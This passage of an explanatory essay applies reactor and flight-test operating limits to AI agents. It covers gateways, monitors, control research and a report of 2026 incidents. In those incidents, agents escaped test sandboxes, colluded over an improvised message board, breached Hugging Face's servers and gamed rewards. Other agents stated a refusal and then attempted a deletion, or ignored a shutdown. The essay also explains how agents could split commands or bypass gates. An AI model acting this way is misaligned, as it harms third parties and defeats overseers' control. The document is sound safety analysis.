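| Design feature | The agent has no permission to delete backups, edit logs or change its own permissions. | Staff need the backups and logs to repair any damage. |
| Safety limit | The agent must never have more than 200 servers out of service at once. If it does, staff disable it, and only the company's risk officer may allow a restart. | With fewer servers, the website could fail in its busiest hour. |
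| Automatic setting | When the agent has 60 servers out of service, the gateway puts it in the safe state. | The number can keep rising for some minutes after the gateway acts. |
| Limiting conditions | Two separate logs must record each command before the gateway releases it. An approval gate must hold any command that affects more than 20 servers until an engineer approves it. | Staff cannot undo changes that nobody recorded, and large changes need a second opinion. |
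| Completion times | If one log fails, staff must repair it within 8 hours or put the agent in the safe state. If both logs fail, or the approval gate does, the gateway must put the agent in the safe state within one minute. | One working log is enough for a short time. Without the gate, a large mistake could go through at once. |
| Surveillance requirements | Every day, a test program sends an unapproved command for 21 dummy servers, and the gate must hold it. Every month, engineers take 60 servers out of service in a copy of the system and check that the gateway acts in time. | A broken gate looks like a working one until somebody tests it. |
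| Safe state | The agent can read information but change nothing. The gateway finishes or reverses half-made changes from a prepared list. A simple program adds servers when traffic rises, and an engineer takes over. | The website still has to cope with its visitors. |

The safety limit comes from load tests, which show that 750 servers can carry the busiest hour. The company also allows for 50 servers that may be out of service because of ordinary faults:

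1,000 − 750 − 50 = 200

The automatic setting has to be much lower. The gateway lets the agent take at most 40 servers a minute out of service. It checks the total once a minute, and it cannot recall commands that it released in the previous two minutes. The count may also miss up to 20 servers that have failed without reporting it:

200 − 40 × (1 + 2) − 20 = 60

Completion times are the part of an agent's operating limits that differ most from a reactor's. Reactor operators may have 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, but an agent that can change 40 servers a minute could do serious damage before an engineer reads the alarm. The gateway therefore has to enforce the shortest time limit itself.

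### What researchers have built

Several groups have worked out parts of such a specification. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an Agent Operational Envelope with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and a level of autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag transactions and file reports, but it may not approve loans and must never tell customers that it has reported them.

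The levels of autonomy run from L0 to L3. An L0 agent only makes suggestions, and an L1 agent proposes plans for a person to approve. An L2 agent acts within its bounds and asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. An L3 agent acts alone and reports afterwards. An agent complies with its envelope only if every step it takes satisfies every part of the envelope. Each part is a yes-or-no condition, so the definition includes no gap like the one between 60 servers and 200.

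Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases from a structured description of an industry's rules. If banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, the method produces cases just above and just below that amount. In a pilot with 1,800 test cases, it covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1 per cent for a common method that invents different types of customer. After statistical correction, it was not significantly better than asking a language model for test cases. These coverage figures don't measure whether agents stayed inside their envelopes.

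The work also includes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a name-conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An agent that passes its tests receives a certificate tied to that version.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that are enforced while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule is triggered when an agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The approval gate in the server specification would be a rule of the same kind. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a set action, or tell the model about the violation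 and ask it for a better plan.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a code-writing agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent if we leave out two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the instructions asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

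The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 79 per cent of those that would break something. With rules, it carried out none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. An F-16 pilot would probably switch off a system that interfered so often, but the owner of a household robot might accept it. The third agent drove a simulated car, and its rules kept it within traffic law in every scenario.

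These results look better than they are, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks they were about to test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, its rules for the household robot caught only 71 per cent of the risky actions, and its rules for the car worked in five of eight scenarios. A company writing limits for its own agent will fall between these cases, because it knows some of the risks in advance.

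Some rules are unsuitable for a gateway. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding which rules a program can enforce while an agent is acting.

| Criterion | Suitable for the gateway | Better left to design, people or audits |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The harm must be prevented before the action | People can judge the harm only afterwards |
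| Observability | The program can see everything it needs before the action | Important facts are missing or come to light later |
| Determinacy of the rule | Somebody can write the rule exactly | The rule needs interpretation |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Mostly judgement |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Staff can correct mistakes later |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what the rule did | The evidence is ambiguous |

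Koch applies the criteria to an agent that buys supplies. Two rules are suitable for the gateway to enforce: only approved vendors may receive orders, and a person must approve purchases above €5,000. Koch leaves a requirement to rank suppliers fairly to periodic audits and human review. In the server specification, the limits of 60 and 200 meet most of the criteria, but a rule against disrupting customers unnecessarily would fail on determinacy and judgement. Koch also warns that filtering commands usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access, which is the reason for the design feature in the first row of the specification. Nobody has yet tested the criteria on working agents.

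A company could use its specification in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims in such cases into those based on assertions, constraints and capabilities. A claim that the server agent stays within its envelope would presumably be constraint-based. It would depend mainly on what the gateway lets through, whereas ControlAI's definitions of a bounded system depend on what the AI can do or will choose to do. What the gateway lets through is easier to show because the gateway is a small program that people wrote.

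### Measuring harm

Coolant pressure can indicate danger in a reactor because too much pressure can burst a pipe. The number of servers out of service indicates only one kind of harm, that a website cannot handle its traffic. An agent could send the whole customer database to a stranger without taking any servers out of service.

Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, has the same difficulty. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model. They accept that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. To guarantee that a chatbot never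 gives harmful advice, for example, the developer would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances.

A measurable substitute for harm can also stop working once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). If the server agent's task is to finish updates quickly while keeping the count below 60, it might learn to leave half-broken servers running, because the count does not include them. A reactor does not have this problem, because the core does not optimise for a low pressure reading.

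Engineers can often define safety for a whole system when they cannot define it for each part. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the term viability domain for a region of operation in which a system stays safe. A vet can monitor an animal by its temperature, breathing and heart rate without knowing what each organ is doing, and operators monitor a reactor core with only a few measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even though nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They also list narrow rules that would be useful now, such as requiring that DNA synthesisers provably cannot make certain pathogens.

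The reply works for the server agent if the company limits permissions as well as quantities. A cap on outgoing data would catch a stolen database, but no useful cap would catch a stolen password, which is only a few bytes long. The company has to make sure that the agent cannot read the password at all. An agent's permissions are the closest equivalent of a reactor's three barriers. Restricting them can therefore limit harms that nobody knows how to measure, but it makes the agent less useful. It does not help with a chatbot whose job is to give advice, because the advice itself could be harmful.

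### Predicting behaviour near the limit

In *The Right Stuff for AI*, Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, recommends that AI developers expand a system's envelope in small steps, as test pilots do. A company could do this by giving a new agent 5 servers, then 20, then 60, and starting again whenever the underlying model changes.

This method works for aircraft partly because warning signs, such as falling damping, appear gradually. O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system may respond differently to the same input, and that the envelope of a system that keeps learning may keep moving. The server agent might also behave well with 50 servers and then, with 60, come across a network setting shared by all 1,000, where a single wrong command could cut them all off. The calculation behind the limit of 60 assumed that the agent could take out no more than 40 servers a minute,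 which would then be false.

In principle, a world model could find this problem before the agent did. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that allocates computing capacity in a data centre, with a world model covering the customers' separate systems, the division of resources and the secure hardware. The model only has to represent what the AI's commands would do, not how the AI reaches its decisions. This is feasible for servers because engineers built them and can map which parts depend on which. Predicting people is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the AI's actions to be safe in every case.

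They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification according to the model, the chance that it really does so for n steps is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. An agent that gives 1,000 commands a day would need an ε of about one in 100,000 for a 99 per cent guarantee over a single day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising the AI for a limited period, then checking it again. This keeps the guarantee for each period meaningful, but the errors still add up over a year.

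Their next answer is that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to predict only one course of events that succeeds, whereas a safety model has to cover every one the AI might start. They also say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That is true and a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

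Bloomfield and Rushby make a different criticism. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps:

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system must do;
3. look for hazards;
4. write safety requirements;
5. check that those requirements deal with all the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. verify that the finished system meets its requirements;
8. put the whole argument together in an assurance case.

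In their view, Guaranteed Safe AI covers only steps 1, 4 and 7, and the missing steps 3, 5 and 8 are the most important and the most likely to fail. They report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a verification failure. They trace the failures behind such accidents to step 5, citing the 737 MAX, whose makers did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a proof that the agent obeys the server specification would not protect the website if the people who wrote the specification forgot about the shared network setting.

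Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want outside experts and regulators to be able to inspect and challenge the written specifications and assumptions, which would help find missing hazards, but only if somebody does the inspecting. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the maker of a general model cannot do steps 1 to 5 because it does not know where customers will use the model. They would leave those steps to whoever builds the application. The company with the servers is well placed to do them because it knows its own network.

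Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. An update could change the agent overnight while its certificate and trial records still described the old version. A contract that fixes the model's version or requires notice of changes would address this more reliably than a technical check.

### Stopping when actions are irreversible

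Stopping the server agent does not by itself make the system safe, just as shutting down a reactor does not. If the agent stops halfway through moving a database, some customers' records may be in the old place and some in the new. If it stops while traffic is rising, the website may fail because nothing is adding servers. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, whose controller nobody can simply switch off on the road, and call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In the illustrative specification, the simple program that adds servers serves as this backup, much like the fallback in the Simplex architecture.

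No fallback can undo an action that is already complete and irreversible. Staff can restart a server, but they cannot recover a secret once a stranger has read it. The gateway therefore has to refuse such actions in advance. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold:

- every effect has to pass through the gate;
- the gate handles actions one at a time, so that it always knows what has already happened;
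- it rejects every unsafe action before release;
- a rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the action.

The server gateway does not meet the second condition, because it releases new commands while earlier ones are still taking effect. The gap between 60 and 200 makes up for this, as the gap between a reactor's trip and its safety limit does. Such a margin works for a quantity that builds up gradually, but there is no equivalent for deleting the only copy of a file, so the gate has to check each such command individually. Alternatively, the company can make the action reversible. Ferrando describes an agent that repairs faults in a computer system and must have approval and a recent checkpoint, a saved copy it can restore, before it applies a fix.

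Ferrando also distinguishes an attempt from its effect. If the agent asks to delete a database and the gate refuses, the database is unchanged, but the log should still record the request. A strict monitor would treat the request as a permanent violation and refuse every later command, including safe ones. A more lenient monitor would refuse the request and keep allowing safe commands. The lenient monitor is better for a careless agent, because refusing safe commands helps nobody. If the agent may be looking for a way past the gate, repeated attempts are the most useful warning the staff will get and should lead them to stop the agent.

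The designer also has to decide whether a broken gate blocks every action (fails closed) or allows every action (fails open). The server specification fails closed, which could do harm during an outage because the agent might be in the middle of the repair. A company could write an exception, as the NRC's template does for its default shutdown rule. For instance, it could let the agent keep starting servers, which costs money but is easy to reverse.

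### Agents that work around their limits

Unlike a wing, an AI agent can read the documentation for the gateway that limits it, test which requests are refused and try another route. An agent can also break a limit it has just said it would respect, even without intending to get around it. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent replied that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the patient database several times and finally tried to run a program that would remove the record. The paper reports similar behaviour in several models, including GPT-4o.

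The evidence is weak. The experiment had only four tasks, its seven models are now old, and the researchers deliberately did not block unsafe actions. The agent may have lost track of its refusal rather than tried to get around it. The experiment does show that an agent's statement about what it will do is not a control. Yu and colleagues propose a separate layer that compares an agent's stated intentions with its actions. They say adapting Simplex to language models is not straightforward, because the failures come from unpredictable reasoning rather than broken hardware or an identifiable error in the code.

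The usual reply is to put the limit where the agent cannot reach it. Ferrando's monitors ignore a model's claim that somebody has approved an action and look for separate evidence of approval. It also matters what a rule examines. Wang and colleagues suggest a check that looks for a delete command in the text of a program. Python has several ways to delete a file, so an agent could get past this check without meaning to. A rule in the storage system that refuses all deletions would block every one of them. Asking the model to reconsider its plan is the weakest enforcement option in *AgentSpec* against an agent trying to get around a limit, because it relies on the same model that proposed the action. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize developers who reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

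An agent can also avoid a limit on single commands by splitting the work. If it needs approval to stop more than 20 servers, it could stop 60 with three commands of 20, and no engineer would see any of them. Koch notes that steps that look harmless individually can add up to an unacceptable result. The running total in the server specification addresses this because the gateway acts when the total reaches 60, however the agent divides the commands.

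Testing is harder to protect because, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn, a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. This weakens the step-by-step trials, in which the engineers take the agent's good behaviour with 5 servers as evidence of how it will behave with 60. If the agent can recognise a trial, the trial is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in ordinary service than a flight test is to the performance of a wing. The daily test of the approval gate is not affected, because a test program sends the command and the engineers are checking the gate.

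But an agent can also be compared to the people who run a reactor, who can understand a limit and work around it, as FirstEnergy's employees did when they misled the NRC about Davis-Besse. An independent team could check an agent's logs as the NRC's resident inspectors check a plant's, although the team would need software to keep up with the agent.

The gateway's protection depends most on Ferrando's condition that every effect passes through the gate. A cloud platform contains a huge amount of software, and a forgotten password on one server could let the agent bypass the gateway, which would still report no violations. AI agents exceeded their authorised limits in several incidents in 2026, so this risk is real. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building the protection up from hardware that reveals tampering, with proofs at each level. Until someone builds such a system at a useful scale,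 a company can make a bypass less likely by keeping the gateway small and giving the agent few permissions, but it cannot prove that no bypass exists.

### What scholars say of the nuclear and flight-test analogies

Most academic comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are not about operating limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the domestic group draws on how regulators keep power plants safe, and Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. One proposal in this group would require AI developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. This resembles the reasoning behind technical specifications, and it requires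 a quantity that represents harm.

Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons object that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also object that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, that the technology changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity because it supplies concepts, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

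Hatz's defence is not enough for a company that wants to copy a reactor's limits, because a mechanism works in a new place only if the conditions that made it work are also present there. But several of the critics' points matter less for such a company than for a treaty. Foreign inspectors might struggle to find a hidden AI system, but the company knows where its own agent is running.

O'Connor's comparison with flight testing has different limits. He points out that developers can repair software much faster than a flawed aircraft, and that AI failures had rarely killed anyone when he wrote in 2023, so the industry was more willing to take risks. He does not know whether AI is inherently harder to analyse or whether engineers lack the right instruments and the decades of experience that aviation has. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful that the theory will be developed. According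 to figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before a better understanding of engineering brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Lee and colleagues think AI developers cannot simply adopt the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. Those cases assume that engineers specified what a system should do before building it, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. Lee and colleagues keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but expect people to update an AI system's safety case as they learn more about the system.

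Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to adopt more of the older practice. They worry more that developers will leave the methods out than that the methods won't fit. They argue that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, not just more effort with the same methods. As of late 2024, none of the company or government safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards that check an AI system while it runs.

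## AI agents that left their authorised limits in 2026, and what the developers did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Each company stopped some of its work and later restarted it on terms it set itself.

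### The Hugging Face breach

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and return a hidden answer as proof. To see everything its models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions, improvised a message board, and over several days from 11 July ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risk, also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

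The agents were looking for help with the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the scoring also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their results. This is an example of Goodhart's law, although the agents had misunderstood the measure they were trying to satisfy.

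Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part. Another stopped because it doubted it had permission, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" on the board. Hyland and colleagues had warned that agents with similar training might collude, and OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

OpenAI had warnings from late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations.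 It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

### Breaches at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, and in one case the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that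 they were too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic admits that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its staff trusted a false description of the barrier, much as the NRC trusted FirstEnergy's description of its inspections at Davis-Besse. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, which amounts to a surveillance requirement. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, and to tell the model which actions are forbidden instead of telling it that they are impossible.

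Other developers and testers reported similar cases. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta disclosed a breach by its Muse model the next day. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

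### What stopped and what restarted

The table includes two kinds of training. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

| Developer and date (2026) | What stopped | What restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 19 July | The ExploitGym runs, then research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet | Each kind of work separately, over the following weeks |
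| OpenAI, after the breach | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | The first after two weeks, the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, by August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Evaluations and most of the training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Each piece of work once it met them |
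| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest |

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training after an 11-day pause. It said that no escape route was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, which does not rule out a hidden route that is difficult to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training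 after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

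GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a model because of how it behaved. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier Astra had done well on this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that had played a smaller part in the July breach, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The good result evidently did not carry over to the next version. Aviation regulators expect that safety results may not carry over when a design changes, which is why the FAA wrote new conditions when Airbus changed the A320's wingtips.

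In November, Anthropic put off pre-training by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. This delay was different because no incident caused it, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

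### Comparison with an exceeded safety limit

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach included something like the first four of the five steps a reactor owner must take after exceeding a safety limit.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Who decided | Required by AI law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Began stopping the test runs on 19 July | OpenAI | No |
| Notify | Told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July | OpenAI | Possibly |
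| Find the cause | Investigated with outside advisers, and let METR and Redwood investigate | OpenAI | No |
| Record it | Published a technical report on 26 August | OpenAI | No |
| Restart with permission | Restarted its largest run on 28 August, with no outside permission | OpenAI | No |

The shutdown came eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack. Hugging Face noticed it first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was responsible.

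The second row is marked "possibly" because two laws might apply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it is doubtful that the breach qualified. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models on its market to report serious incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol was on that market, unlike the research model, so this requirement may have covered it.

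OpenAI investigated the cause largely in public. It named four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. METR and Redwood had access because OpenAI allowed it, whereas the NTSB can demand records after an air crash. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation.

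Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then putting it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that cheating caused the July breaches. Anthropic says it was probably not the only cause.

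Anthropic had resumed its evaluations by 31 August, while it was still analysing what had gone wrong. The reactor rule would not allow this, because the owner has to find the cause before the NRC will consider a restart. OpenAI's restart in early July is a better argument for the rule, because the company repaired one known flaw without understanding what its agents had been doing, and the breach followed within days. If an outside body had insisted on a full explanation, somebody might have connected the crash with what the other team had seen in May. But that body might also have accepted the first plausible account, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

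A training run is easier to shut down than a reactor because a model that is not running needs no cooling, so developers can stop it without a long sequence of steps to reach a safe state. An agent that is still running may be harder to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a shutdown command, so staff had to intervene manually.

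### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Most leading developers have a written safety framework. It defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and the safeguards required at each one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions in these frameworks under which a company would halt development or release because its safeguards were too weak.

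OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 per cent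 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to deal with requests that Astra did not refuse, including software that checks conversations and restricted access to Astra's most advanced abilities.

A capability threshold is closer to a reactor's limiting condition for operation than to its safety limit. It describes what a model could do rather than what it is doing, and a company whose model crosses it may continue with more protection.

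OpenAI has also adopted something like a completion time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. An hour is a long time for an agent that acts in seconds, and OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically, as a reactor trip does. The classifier Anthropic uses in its evaluations already blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

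The companies can rewrite their frameworks without outside approval, whereas a reactor owner would need a licence amendment to make a comparable change. OpenAI announced on 18 August, between the Hugging Face breach and Astra's release, that it would change the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets California's act and the EU's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, so commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework are probably harder to enforce. US reactor owners gained similar freedom when they moved material out of the technical specifications into manuals they control.

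Anthropic changed its commitment more fundamentally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would not train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Security Careers Help, a website that relays reporting by TIME, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It would therefore have no commitment to delay if it saw a grave risk but thought a competitor was ahead. Anthropic promised instead to be more open about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also publishes the Anthropic Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The policy may therefore not have required the delay Anthropic announced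 in November.

In September 2026 OpenAI publicly supported requiring safety cases before training runs for the most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. Before training, the developer does not know what the model will be able to do, so the argument would have to rely mainly on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run. Those are easier to demonstrate than a model's good intentions, although the July breach showed that OpenAI had overestimated its isolation. The requirement would be much stronger if somebody outside the company could reject the case.

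### Voluntary arrangements and binding rules

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which a company can do alone by putting safety before speed, and pacing across the industry, which needs governments and competitors to cooperate. Voluntary steps have the advantage of speed. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra after reaching its conclusion on 7 August, without waiting for a regulator to approve new wording. Developers also argue that a company that restricts only itself will only fall behind. In his November essay, Amodei called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

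Commercial pressure is the main argument against relying on developers' own measures, as Anthropic's example shows. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had raised about $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before it announced the rule.

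By then the developers no longer defended purely voluntary arrangements. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, licensed outsiders to test models, and a regulator to have the power to ban a release. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. This resembles ControlAI's proposed limit on general intelligence, though ControlAI's is far lower.

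Critics also object to the laws that companies propose. In October, Tom's Hardware described a bill that Anthropic was lobbying for. It would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An outside evaluator would report the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge to block the release. The NRC, by contrast, can order a reactor to shut down without going to court first. The bill would not have applied to the research model in the July breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

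### Powers to order a halt

The European Commission has the strongest existing power specific to AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power to take a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol off sale in Europe, but the power does not clearly cover a training run in California or a model that stays inside its developer. OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get round oversight.

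The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and California's act provides for fines and reports but not shutdown orders. An injured company could ask a court for an injunction, but it would first have to know who had attacked it, and Hugging Face did not know for several days.

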